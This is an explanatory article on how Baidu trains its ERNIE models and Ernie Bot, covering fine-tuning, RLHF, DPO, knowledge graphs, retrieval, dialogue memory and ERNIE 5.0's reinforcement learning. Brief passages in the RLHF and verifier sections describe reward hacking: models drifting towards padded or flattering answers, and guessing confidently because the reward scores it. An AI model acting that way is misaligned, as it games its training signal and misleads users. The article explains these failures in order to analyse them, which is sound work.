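# Baidu's alignment and reliability methods for ERNIE: fine-tuning, human feedback, knowledge and retrieval

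## What did Baidu say it did to make Ernie Bot reliable?

Ernie Bot (文心一言, or Wenxin Yiyan) is a chatbot that the Chinese search company Baidu introduced in Beijing on 16 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It runs on ERNIE, a family of language models that Baidu began in 2019. A language model is a neural network that writes by predicting, piece by piece, which text is likely to come next. Likely text can be false or not what the user asked for, so any company that turns a language model into a chatbot has to deal with both problems.

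In its launch release, Baidu (2023) promised "accurate, logical, and fluent responses approaching human level" and listed six techniques that it had used to train the chatbot. Baidu gave the list in a single sentence, without definitions. The terms mean roughly this:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): training a model to imitate example answers to instructions.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): training a model to produce answers that score well on a reward model, a second model fitted to human preferences.
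- Prompting, or "Prompt Learning" in the release: steering a model through the wording of the text it receives.
- Knowledge enhancement: putting structured facts into a model's training, or supplying them when it answers.
- Retrieval augmentation: searching for documents and giving them to the model as material for its answer.
- Dialogue augmentation: keeping a conversation coherent, with methods such as memory and planning.

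Outsiders could test little of this on launch day, when only invited users got access. Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, relied on slides and pre-recorded video, according to Feng and Pan's *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview* (2023). Baidu acknowledged in the release that models of this type "are still far from perfect".

Haifeng Wang, Baidu's chief technology officer, said the chatbot came from two lines of in-house models, ERNIE and PLATO. ERNIE, which Baidu says stands for Enhanced Representation of Knowledge Integration, started as a model for understanding language and grew into a platform covering many languages, media and industries. Li had told investors in February 2023 that the chatbot was based on ERNIE 3.0, TechNode (2023) reported. PLATO is Baidu's series of dialogue models. PLATO-XL dates from September 2021, according to a Chinese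 press article translated in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology.

In a spring 2023 talk in Zhuhai, covered in Huanqiu's Chinese news report *百度CTO王海峰:文心一言落地水到渠成,带来三大产业机会*, Wang also said that all large language models use three of the six techniques (SFT, RLHF and prompting), while the other three (knowledge, retrieval and dialogue enhancement) build on strengths Baidu already had. At the launch, Wang had said that ERNIE and PLATO already made some use of the common techniques, according to the Chinese website yfchuhai. Calling them common fits the research of the time. *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向*, a 2023 Chinese review of models like ChatGPT by 刘, 户 and colleagues, treated alignment with human preferences as one of the field's five main areas. Baidu's claim to something special therefore rested on knowledge, retrieval and dialogue, although it is mostly the common techniques that enable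 a language model to answer questions.

### Why a pre-trained model needs further training

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of a model's training. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

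Ernie Bot's training data included trillions of web pages, billions of search and image queries, and a knowledge graph with some 550 billion facts, according to BestHub. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. BestHub's article is a translated repost, so the figures may be inaccurate. It also reports that Wang admitted at the launch that the model was not fully trained.

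Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes a model at this stage, which the company pre-trained on 33.5 trillion tokens and released with no later training. Baidu offers it to developers as a starting point for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers need to train it further because a purely pre-trained model continues text rather than answering questions. Given the line "How do I renew my passport?", it may well produce three more questions, since many web pages containing that line are lists of questions.

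A chatbot that follows instructions perfectly can still hallucinate, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact. The pre-training objective partly explains this. A famous poet's year of birth recurs in thousands of documents, so the model gives it a high probability. If the poet is obscure, dozens of years may be about equally probable, and the model will still state one of them just as confidently. Models make the same kind of error about facts that changed after their training data ended, and in summaries, when they add a detail that is typical of such documents but missing from the one being summarized.

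### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT addresses the failure to answer. The developer assembles instructions, pairs each with a good answer, and continues training on the pairs. The objective is the same as in pre-training, except that usually only the tokens of the answer count:

loss = −Σ log p(next answer token | instruction, answer so far)

The right next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. Training to reduce this loss over many examples moves the model's responses towards the form of the demonstrations. The model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it, to keep to the requested length or format, and to decline certain requests if the examples include such refusals.

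The effect on truthfulness is less certain. Examples with "I don't know" in the right places can teach a model to admit when it lacks an answer. But examples full of details the model didn't learn in pre-training can teach it to make up similar details, because that is the easiest way to imitate them. SFT also gives the model only one good answer per instruction, without showing which other answers are slightly worse and which are terrible.

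### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF supplies that missing information. The developer normally starts with the fine-tuned model and first collects comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one. Choosing an answer takes less time than writing one, and people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written.

The developer then fits the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns that difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and training minimises, over all the comparisons,

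loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Suppose the reward model assigns a reward of 1.2 to the answer the annotator chose and 0.4 to the rejected one. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, and further training would widen the gap between the rewards. If the two rewards were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, about three times as high.

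The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. This matters for reliability because the comparisons establish that one answer is better than another without setting a level above which an answer counts as true. If both answers contain an invented date, one of them is still rated better.

In the last step the developer trains the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot writes a complete answer, called a rollout, and the reward model scores it. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The score includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that the process started with:

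score = r − β · log(p_now / p_start)

Here p_now is the probability the chatbot currently assigns to the answer, p_start is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and an answer with a reward of 1.2 has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, which leaves a score of 0.9.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's preferences. It was trained on comparisons between answers like those the starting model writes, so its scores are most reliable for similar answers. Without the penalty, training tends to produce answers that score very well but that people would dislike, such as padded or flattering ones. The chatbot hardly changes if the penalty is too strong.

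How well RLHF reduces hallucination depends on what annotators notice. If they look up the claims in both answers, they will prefer the accurate one, and the reward model can learn that preference. But annotators who judge by impression may prefer a fluent false answer to a hesitant true one, and RLHF then trains the chatbot to produce more answers like it. It is therefore hard to tell how RLHF affected a chatbot's accuracy without knowing how the annotators worked.

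### Prompting, and where each technique acts

Prompting is much simpler. A model's answers depend on how a request is worded, so a developer can put standing instructions (such as "answer only from the passage below") or a few worked examples before the user's question. This doesn't change the model's weights. "Prompt learning" can also mean training a model on tasks phrased as prompts, or tuning a small set of numbers that serve as a prompt. Baidu didn't specify in its release which of these it meant.

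Baidu wrote in the release that it "trained" Ernie Bot with all six techniques, but not all of them necessarily change the model's weights. SFT and RLHF do. Retrieval augmentation and plain prompting change the input the model receives when it answers. Knowledge enhancement and dialogue augmentation can do either. An entry on Baidu's technology for the World Internet Conference, in China Daily's *Collection* (2023), credits it with a breakthrough in "knowledge internalization and externalization", which presumably refers to facts absorbed into the weights and facts supplied from outside. Similarly, a conversation can become more coherent because the developer trained the model on dialogues or because a memory component adds earlier turns to its input.

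The right-hand column below follows from how the methods work. Baidu did not match techniques to failures in its launch release.

| Technique | What it changes | Failure it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Weights | Continuing the user's text instead of answering; ignoring instructions |
| RLHF | Weights | Answers that people rate as unhelpful, evasive or offensive |
| Prompting | Input | Misreading the task or the desired form of the answer |
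| Knowledge enhancement | Weights, input or both | Wrong facts about people, places and things |
| Retrieval augmentation | Input | Outdated facts, and facts missing from the training data |
| Dialogue augmentation | Weights, input or both | Losing the thread; contradicting earlier turns |

Knowledge enhancement and retrieval, which Wang counted among Baidu's strengths, are the techniques that mainly address hallucination in the strict sense. In the Zhuhai talk, Wang showed Ernie Bot answering a question about "China Compound Eye", a radar for observing deep space, and writing a news story about it that included recent research. Huanqiu presented the examples as signs of up-to-date and accurate knowledge. But Baidu chose the examples, and they don't show how the same model would have done without retrieval.

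### What Baidu disclosed about its training in 2023

The launch release names SFT and RLHF but gives almost no detail about either. It doesn't give the number of example answers or comparisons, or describe who wrote or judged them. It also omits the size and accuracy of the reward model, the reinforcement learning algorithm, and the strength of the drift penalty. It reports no ablations, which are experiments in which a developer removes one technique and measures what gets worse. Without ablations, even a very accurate Ernie Bot would have been weak evidence that any particular technique on the list worked, because the accuracy could have come from any of the six, or from a larger model and more data.

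How Baidu's RLHF affected hallucination depends mostly on what Baidu told its annotators to do. It may have directly reduced hallucination if they were asked to check facts against a search engine, but it could have reduced or increased it if they were asked which answer they liked.

Baidu said more about feedback from users. In the launch release, Li promised a mechanism to combine user feedback and developers' calls to the model with successive rounds of improvement. DW's *China* reported that Li expected "massive" feedback from opening the chatbot to the general public on 31 August 2023. Baidu could in principle use such feedback to train a reward model, but it did not say in the launch release that it would. User feedback is also a poor substitute for careful comparisons on factual questions, since people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer.

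By then Baidu was describing its models by their abilities. Wang named understanding, generation, logic and memory as the core ones at a conference at Tsinghua University on 21 September 2023, according to Huanqiu's *百度CTO王海峰:知识增强大语言模型具备人工智能的四项基础能力*. Outsiders can learn even less about training from a list of abilities than from a list of techniques. Baidu was more specific later, in the model card for ERNIE 4.5, where it lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model) and a modified form of reinforcement learning.

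### The main ERNIE releases since 2023

Ernie Bot has run on a succession of models, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

- March 2023: Ernie Bot, at first for invited users only.
- October 2023: ERNIE 4.0, which Baidu launched at its annual conference in Beijing, as TechPowerUp (2023) relayed from the company's release. Li told the audience that Ernie was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4", Fortune (2023) reported.
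- March 2025: ERNIE 4.5, a model for text, images, audio and video, and ERNIE X1, a reasoning model. China Daily (2025) reported that both were free for individual users.
- January 2026: ERNIE 5.0. Baidu (2025) had unveiled it on 13 November 2025, and the full release followed on 22 January, with 2.4 trillion parameters (another word for weights) by the company's count, according to China Daily (2026).
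- Spring 2026: ERNIE 5.1, which Baidu released without publishing the weights, The Decoder noted.
- 5 November 2026: ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, the pre-trained model described above, with open weights.
- 11 November 2026: ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, the first version of that model with post-training, meaning all the training after pre-training that shapes how a model answers. It came out through Baidu's cloud service, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). Baidu published the weights on 24 November, as reported in TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). A news search in early December turned up no full ERNIE 5.5 Flash without the Preview label.

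## How do knowledge enhancement, retrieval and dialogue augmentation work?

Baidu divides knowledge enhancement into internalized knowledge, which is stored in the model's weights, and externalized knowledge, which is supplied when the model answers. Haifeng Wang drew this distinction when Baidu introduced Ernie Bot, according to The Stewardship Report's *Baidu Unveils ERNIE Bot, AI Model with multimodal capabilities*.

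The difference matters most when facts change. If a sprinter sets a new record, Baidu has to train the model again to update its internalized knowledge, but can update its externalized knowledge by adding one document. Users can also check a document, whereas they can't simply look up a fact in the model's billions of weights. The advantage of internalized knowledge is that it doesn't depend on a search, which can go wrong.

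Baidu has published far more about internalized knowledge. The main papers date from 2019 to 2021 and describe research models older than Ernie Bot.

### Hiding whole names: the first ERNIE

*ERNIE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds on BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in blanks. The training program hides a random 15% of the words in a text (or of the characters, in Chinese), and the model predicts them from the rest. The paper illustrates the weakness of this method with a sentence about Harry Potter, J. K. Rowling's series of novels. If the program hides only "Potter", the model can guess it from "Harry" without learning who wrote the books.

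ERNIE's training program therefore also hides whole phrases and names. When all of "J. K. Rowling" is hidden, the best remaining clue is the title, so the model has to connect the books with their author. The method needs software that detects where a name starts and ends, but no database of facts.

To measure the effect, Sun and colleagues trained versions of the model on a tenth of their data and tested them on judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task that hardly tests memory for facts. Accuracy was 76.8% when training hid only single characters, 77.3% when it also hid phrases, and 77.6% when it hid names as well. Training the last version on all the data raised accuracy to 78.4%, so hiding phrases and names helped about as much as using ten times more text.

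The paper also shows six passages with a name or term missing, and ERNIE filled in five of them correctly. In the sixth, it gave Melbourne as the capital of Australia, while BERT produced characters that don't name any city. ERNIE had learned what kind of word belonged there, which made its mistake more plausible and harder to notice.

### Training on a knowledge graph: ERNIE 3.0

The first ERNIE learned facts only from text. *ERNIE 3.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) added a Baidu knowledge graph with more than 50 million facts to the training data of a 10-billion-parameter model. The training program joins a triple from the graph to an encyclopedia sentence that mentions both of the triple's entities. It then hides either the relation in the triple or some words of the sentence.

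In the paper's example, the triple is (Andersen, Write, Nightingale), and the sentence is "The Nightingale is written by Danish author Hans Christian Andersen." If the program hides "Write", the model has to find both names in the sentence and work out how they are connected. If the program hides "Nightingale" in the sentence, the model can take the word from the triple. "Danish" would be harder to predict, since the triple doesn't contain Andersen's nationality.

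Baidu matched triples and sentences automatically, so some pairs are probably wrong. For example, a sentence about Andersen reading *The Nightingale* to friends could be paired with a triple saying he wrote it, although the sentence doesn't establish that. The graph also made up only 0.7 billion of the roughly 540 billion tokens in the data, or 0.13%, before Baidu repeated it ten times.

Sun and colleagues tested the method by training a smaller model with and without it. They compared the two versions on relation extraction, in which a model names the relation between two entities in a sentence. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong answers, rose from 75.56 to 77.36 on Chinese literature and from 58.19 to 59.75 on financial news. These are real gains, but they don't show that the model would write fewer false statements, because relation extraction is almost the same as the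 training task.

In a more direct test of hallucination, the full model had to answer factual questions without any documents. ERNIE 3.0 got 20.64% right, compared with 14.21% for the larger, 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α, another Chinese model. The two models were trained on different text, so the knowledge graph may not explain the gap.

Baidu's best-known evidence for knowledge enhancement is weaker than it looks. The World Internet Conference entry, *The Key Technologies of Knowledge-enhanced Large Language Model* (China Daily, 2023), credits the technique with helping Baidu take first place on SuperGLUE, an English benchmark of language understanding, with a score 0.8 points above the human level. ERNIE 3.0 did score 90.6 in July 2021, against 89.8 for people, but the second-place model scored 90.4. Sun and colleagues also list no knowledge graph in this version's English training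 data, only Wikipedia, books, news, stories and web text.

### Credible text before Ernie Bot: ERNIE 3.0 Titan

In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) enlarged the model to 260 billion parameters and added two training objectives meant to make its text credible and controllable.

For credibility, they took 2 million real paragraphs, gave ERNIE 3.0 the first one to three sentences of each and had it write the rest. Titan then learned to tell the real paragraphs from the generated ones, by minimising

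loss = −Σ log p(correct label | paragraph)

The paper calls this loss self-supervised, because the labels require no human annotation, and adversarial, because the fake texts come from a model that imitates real text. After training, Titan can score several of its own drafts and keep the one that looks most like human writing.

However, the labels record whether a person or ERNIE 3.0 wrote the text, not whether it is true, so a person's false claim still counts as real. Sun and colleagues expected the classifier to catch repeated words, clumsy sentences and contradictions, but it would probably miss a wrong date in a fluent sentence.

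The controllable loss is ordinary next-token prediction with a description in front of the text:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | description, text so far)

The description can cover genre, topic, keywords, sentiment and length. For a football report, it might list the topic "sports", the keywords "Lampard, Chelsea, UCL", a positive sentiment and a length of about 85 words. The training program leaves the description out half the time so that the model doesn't come to depend on it. Users can write their own descriptions to get the kind of text they want, but this doesn't make the text true.

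For the human evaluation, the researchers collected 467 prompts across 13 tasks, and annotators scored the outputs from 0 to 2. They scored accuracy on only four of the tasks, which had 118 prompts. Titan averaged 1.09 for accuracy and ERNIE 3.0 averaged 0.88. On the 30 factual questions, Titan scored 1.30 and ERNIE 3.0 scored 1.03. Titan also beat OpenAI's GPT-3, by 1.09 to 0.72, on a subset that excluded questions about Chinese history, geography and culture.

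Titan was 26 times the size of ERNIE 3.0, so these scores don't show what the credibility loss contributed. In the one experiment that isolated the loss, a small model learned to fill in blanks faster with it. No experiment tested whether the loss also made Titan's text more accurate.

### Retrieval: one question from search to answer

Baidu has described externalized knowledge mostly as a product feature. Ernie Bot 3.5, from 2023, had what Baidu called "Knowledge Snippet Enhancement". According to The Decoder's *Baidus unveils Ernie Bot 3.5*, the system identifies the knowledge a question needs, uses it to find suitable answers and adds to the prompt. China Daily lists a similar "knowledge point enhancement" at the input and output stages but doesn't explain what happens at the output.

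Retrieval does the same with documents, and Baidu's research papers describe the steps. Suppose a user is chatting about the Chinese sprinter Su Bingtian and asks, "What's his fastest 100 metres?" The answer is 9.83 seconds, which he ran at the Tokyo Olympics.

The system first needs a query that makes sense outside the conversation, such as "Su Bingtian 100 metres record". In *PLATO-K*, Bao, He and colleagues (2022) trained a Baidu dialogue model to write such queries using examples from DuSinc, a dataset of human conversations that records what people searched for and how they used the results.

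Next comes the search. A keyword engine can miss a passage that has "personal best" where the query has "record". Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, a Baidu paper on search, used two neural networks to compare meanings instead, both starting from an ERNIE 2.0 model. One network turns every passage into a vector, or list of numbers, in advance. The other does the same to the question when it arrives, and the similarity is the dot product of the two:

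sim(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p)

With vectors of only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02 to a passage at (0.9, 0.5), but only 0.70 to one at (0.2, 0.9). The first passage therefore ranks higher. Training moves the vectors of questions towards those of relevant passages and away from the rest, by minimising

loss = −log [ e^sim(q, relevant) / (e^sim(q, relevant) + Σ e^sim(q, irrelevant)) ]

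The hard part of training a retriever is knowing which passages are irrelevant. Qu and colleagues used MS MARCO, a collection of Bing questions and 8.8 million passages. Its annotators had marked only 1.1 relevant passages per question on average. For 100 questions, Qu and colleagues read the unmarked passages that their system ranked highest and found that about 70% were relevant. Treating these relevant passages as irrelevant during training teaches a retriever to avoid good answers.

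The researchers used a second, slower type of network, which reads the question and the passage together, to remove doubtful training examples. They measured retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the first relevant passage always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. The score fell from 33.3 to 26.0 when they added high-ranking "irrelevant" passages without checking them, but rose to 36.4 when they used the slower network to filter them. It reached 37.0 when they added 1.7 million more questions labelled by that network. Such a network is also fast enough to re-rank a shortlist while the user waits, but not millions of passages.

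The system then puts the best passages into the prompt. Baidu's model card for ERNIE 4.5 includes a suggested template with places for the references, the date and the question. The model predicts the answer token by token as usual, but if a passage contains "9.83", that number becomes much more probable in the answer.

Errors can enter at every step. On Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, the top 20 passages from RocketQA contained the answer for 82.7% of questions, compared with 59.1% for a keyword method. The top 100 passages still lacked the answer for 11.5% of questions. When Qu and colleagues added a program that picks the answer out of the passages, it matched the reference answer exactly for 42.8% of questions. Exact matching rejects some correct answers, but the wide gap between finding a passage with the answer and matching the answer exactly suggests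 that many errors occurred after the search. RocketQA raised the share of questions with an answer in the top 100 to 88.5%, from 85.4% for DPR, an earlier retriever. With the same answer-picking program for both retrievers, exact matches rose only from 41.5% to 42.0%.

A search can also return a bad source. When Bao and colleagues' system searched for the question about Su Bingtian, it found a page about a 9.91-second race in Madrid. The model's reply matched that page but gave an outdated record.

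A chatbot can also make mistakes when its source is correct. RocketQA's answer-picking program copies words from a passage, so it can choose the wrong words but can't invent any. A chatbot writes its own sentences, so it may combine the passage with something false from its weights or merge two passages about different races. Having the right document in the prompt makes these errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

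It is less clear how Ernie Bot itself handles these steps. The Stewardship Report describes semantic search that pulls in current references, and China Daily reports that optimising the search engine and the language model together made answers more accurate and up to date. Neither gives figures or mentions RocketQA. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, covers two successors to RocketQA, one of which adds a passage-centred pre-training stage.

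Baidu extended retrieval to image generation in November 2024, when it announced iRAG (image-based retrieval-augmented generation). An image generator trained on few photographs of a particular car or building will produce something similar but wrong. iRAG draws on the large image collection of Baidu's search engine to give the generator real pictures of the object. The same kinds of error can occur as with text. The search may find the wrong model of car, or the generator may change details it should have kept. Baidu presented iRAG as a product technology, not as a research result with an ablation.

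### Memory, context and planning: the PLATO papers

For dialogue augmentation, China Daily names three abilities (dialogue memory, in-context understanding and dialogue planning) and attributes them to a dialogue model with a hundred billion parameters. The PLATO-XL and PLATO-K papers document the methods in smaller models than the one Baidu credits, with 11 billion and up to 22 billion parameters respectively.

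A dialogue model has no access to earlier conversations unless they are included in its input. *Long Time No See! Open-Domain Conversation with Long-Term Persona Memory* (2022) presents PLATO-LTM, which gives a dialogue model a user memory for personal details the user mentions and a chatbot memory for what the chatbot has said about itself. If a user mentions a peanut allergy in March and asks for a snack in May, the system must have saved the allergy so that it can retrieve it and take it into account.

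*UniMC* (2023), a later paper that also uses the Chinese dataset DuLeMon, scores these steps separately because each can fail. DuLeMon contains conversations in which each partner has a persona. In one part the chatbot knows only its own persona, and in the other it also knows some of the user's.

The PLATO-LTM researchers report that memory made long conversations more consistent and engaging. But a chatbot can be consistent without being truthful, for example if it always claims to have grown up in Harbin. The researchers also planned to study reinforcement learning from human feedback for long conversations, a year before Baidu listed that technique for Ernie Bot.

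Context understanding starts with tracking who said what. The first ERNIE learned from forum threads. Its training program marked questions and replies, replaced some with random sentences, and trained the model to classify whether the conversation was real. PLATO-K also marks each speaker. Bao and colleagues pre-trained it on social media discussions and on texts such as news and encyclopedias, then fine-tuned it on conversations between people, partly because social media comments can be biased or sarcastic.

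PLATO-K's best-documented planning step is deciding whether to search. The model should leave the query empty when no facts are needed, but it sometimes gets this wrong. In one published conversation, it looked up *One Hundred Years of Solitude* and recited facts about the novel that were accurate but interrupted the flow.

For the human evaluation, each model talked to itself for five rounds on 50 casual and 50 knowledge-intensive topics, and three crowdworkers rated every conversation. They recorded whether each utterance contained checkable facts and whether those facts were accurate. The results for the knowledge-intensive topics are below. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming that only utterances with facts could count as accurate.

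| Model | Utterances with facts | Utterances with accurate facts | Accurate share of those with facts | Utterances with inaccurate facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO-XL | 10.8% | 6.8% | 63% | 4.0% |
| PLATO-K without search | 42.8% | 33.6% | 79% | 9.2% |
| PLATO-K with search | 52.8% | 44.4% | 84% | 8.4% |

PLATO-K stated many more facts than PLATO-XL, and a larger share of them were correct. But it stated so many more that the proportion of all its utterances containing inaccurate facts roughly doubled. Raters also found PLATO-K much more engaging, scoring it 0.97 against 0.65 for PLATO-XL.

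Comparing the two versions of PLATO-K is the fairest test of search, since PLATO-XL was half the size and had less training. Search raised the accurate share from 79% to 84%. This effect is modest and the evidence for it is limited, because the test covered only 50 topics and had no human user in the conversation. On casual topics, search barely changed the accurate share, and coherence fell slightly, from 0.978 to 0.956.

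### The same methods in current models

Baidu's report on ERNIE 5.0 lists "structured knowledge sources" among the text data. The phrase could refer to a knowledge graph, tables or other databases, and it doesn't show whether Baidu still pairs triples with sentences. The 0.7 billion tokens of the 2021 graph would make up only about 0.002% of the 33.5 trillion on which Baidu pre-trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base. But Ernie Bot's graph was reportedly some 11,000 times larger than the one in ERNIE 3.0, so the gains from using a graph, which were small in 2021, may now be larger or smaller.

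Retrieval is easier to trace because the ERNIE 4.5 template lets any developer connect the published model to a search engine. But the template covers only the last steps, and the quality of the answers also depends on the search engine the developer chooses.

Longer inputs have partly replaced dialogue memory. PLATO-K was trained on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, while ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview accepts about a million, enough to hold almost any single conversation. A chatbot still needs to store a fact such as a user's peanut allergy to remember it in the next conversation.

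## How does Baidu now fine-tune ERNIE and train it by reinforcement learning?

Even with the right document in its prompt, a model can misread or ignore it, and how well it uses its input depends largely on post-training. In 2023 Baidu only named its post-training methods, but it has since described its reinforcement learning in some detail. Most of the rewards it describes come from verifiers (rules, programs or models that check an answer) rather than from a reward model trained on human preferences.

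### ERNIE 4.5: learning from pairs of answers

For its 2025 models, Baidu lists a modified reinforcement learning method called unified preference optimization (UPO). According to the model card, *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B PT*, each model went through SFT combined with either UPO or direct preference optimization (DPO).

DPO uses the same comparisons as RLHF without fitting a reward model to them. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains the shortcut. RLHF looks for the chatbot with the highest average score, r − β · log(p_now / p_start). For the ideal chatbot, the equation also works backwards, so the reward follows from the chatbot's own probabilities:

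r = β · log(p_now / p_start) + c

The term c depends only on the prompt. It is therefore the same for both answers and cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(p_now / p_start) for the better answer − log(p_now / p_start) for the worse answer])

At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the better answer four times as probable and the worse one half as probable. The bracket is then log 8, or 2.08, and the loss falls to 0.59.

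The loss depends only on how probable the better answer is relative to the worse one. If the better answer becomes half as probable and the worse one a quarter as probable, the loss still falls, to 0.66. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared, which could be worse than either.

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that DPO also generates no new answers during training. This saves a lot of computing, but it means DPO can't correct an error that the model only starts making during training. The 2025 survey adds that DPO explores fewer kinds of answer than reinforcement learning and handles mislabelled pairs less well.

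Less is known about UPO, because the model card doesn't include a formula for it. A 2024 paper by other researchers uses the same name for a different method, so its formula doesn't describe Baidu's UPO. Outside developers can apply DPO to ERNIE 4.5 with Baidu's *ERNIEKit*, a public set of training tools that also supports SFT.

### ERNIE 5.0: rewards from verifiers

Baidu's ERNIE Team published the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* in February 2026. The team used the same post-training pipeline as for ERNIE 4.5, SFT and then reinforcement learning, and "further extended" its verifier system. So ERNIE 4.5 probably had verifiers too, although its model card mentions only the preference methods.

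The SFT examples teach ERNIE 5.0 to follow instructions and to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Reinforcement learning then combines reasoning, instruction following and agent tasks, in which the model uses tools. It runs in several stages and covers images and other media as well as text.

One maths problem in the report is to find the number of ways to join the 24 corners of a regular polygon in pairs, using 12 segments of equal length. The answer is 113, so a verifier only has to compare the model's final number with 113. It doesn't need to judge whether the explanation sounds convincing, which human annotators can get wrong. But the verifier may reward faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number.

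The training method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek popularized. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1 each, while the rest get 0, the average is 0.25. The right answers then have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before some rescaling. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

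This can encourage hallucination if the verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. When a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, a guess scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Deducting points for wrong answers can remove the incentive to guess. The ERNIE Team doesn't list its verifiers, give their error rates or explain how they score "I don't know". Baidu also didn't disclose the training data or reward models for ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, a 2025 model for reasoning about images, according to *Ernie 5 is huge and natively generates multiple media*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

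### Four fixes for slow and unstable training

Most of the post-training chapter in the ERNIE 5.0 report is about making reinforcement learning work at all on such a large model. The ERNIE Team describes four methods for doing this.

The unbiased replay buffer is meant to reduce the time chips spend idle. Generating rollouts takes up more than 90% of the training time, and a few very long ones can leave most of the chips waiting. An earlier method, APRIL, starts more rollouts than it needs, trains on the ones that finish first and continues the rest later. But short answers usually belong to easy questions, so the model trains on easy questions first and hard ones in a group afterwards. Baidu's buffer keeps every question in its original batch, and idle chips start on later batches while the longest answer in the current one is still being generated. With 16 questions per batch and four batches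 in the buffer, up to 64 questions can be in progress at once. The chapter gives no figure for the time saved.

Multi-granularity clipping addresses a mismatch between the software that generates the rollouts and the software that updates the weights, which compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. ERNIE 5.0 is especially sensitive to this because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and a rounding difference can change which ones are used. The errors can lead to what the team calls entropy collapse, a sharp rise or fall in entropy early in training. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If it drops too far, the model writes almost the same answer every time, leaving few differences to compare within a group of answers.

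A technique called IcePop excludes tokens for which the two programs disagree too much:

k = p_train / p_rollout

If the range were 0.5 to 2, for example, a token with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 would have a k of 1.2, so training would use it. A token with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 would have a k of 3, so training would ignore it.

Baidu first combined IcePop with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that treats each answer as a whole, and applied the test to whole answers as well. This threw out many low-entropy answers, and entropy soon collapsed. The team then went back to testing each token separately, while still limiting the size of each update by the change in the whole answer's probability:

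s = (p_new / p_old)^(1 / number of tokens)

objective = min(s · A, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function keeps s between the two limits. If ε is 0.2 and the answer is good, training gains nothing from raising s above 1.2, so a single update can't change the model too much. The team's training curves show that the mixed version avoided the early collapse. This is the only experimental comparison in the post-training chapter, and it covers training stability rather than the accuracy of ERNIE's answers.

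Masking well-learned answers prevents the model from practising what it can already do. The training program tracks how often the model gets each question right. If the rate is above a threshold, the program gives less weight, or none, to the model's low-entropy answers, but an unusual solution to the same question can still count. This shifts training towards hard questions and makes the model less likely to settle on one way of answering.

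Adaptive hints help with questions that the model never gets right. If all eight answers earn zero, the average is also zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The training program therefore adds the opening part of a worked solution to the prompt, and the model continues from there. The share of the reasoning that it reveals is

p = p₀ · exp(−γ · t · pass)

Here p₀ is the initial share, γ is the decay rate, t is the number of training iterations so far, and pass is the model's chance, after SFT, of answering that question correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. The table uses illustrative values of p₀ = 0.5 and γ = 0.01.

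| Pass rate after SFT | Hint at t = 0 | Hint at t = 200 | Hint at t = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the full reasoning is 1,000 tokens long, after 200 iterations the model receives about 100 tokens of it for a question with a pass rate of 0.8, and about 335 for one with a pass rate of 0.2.

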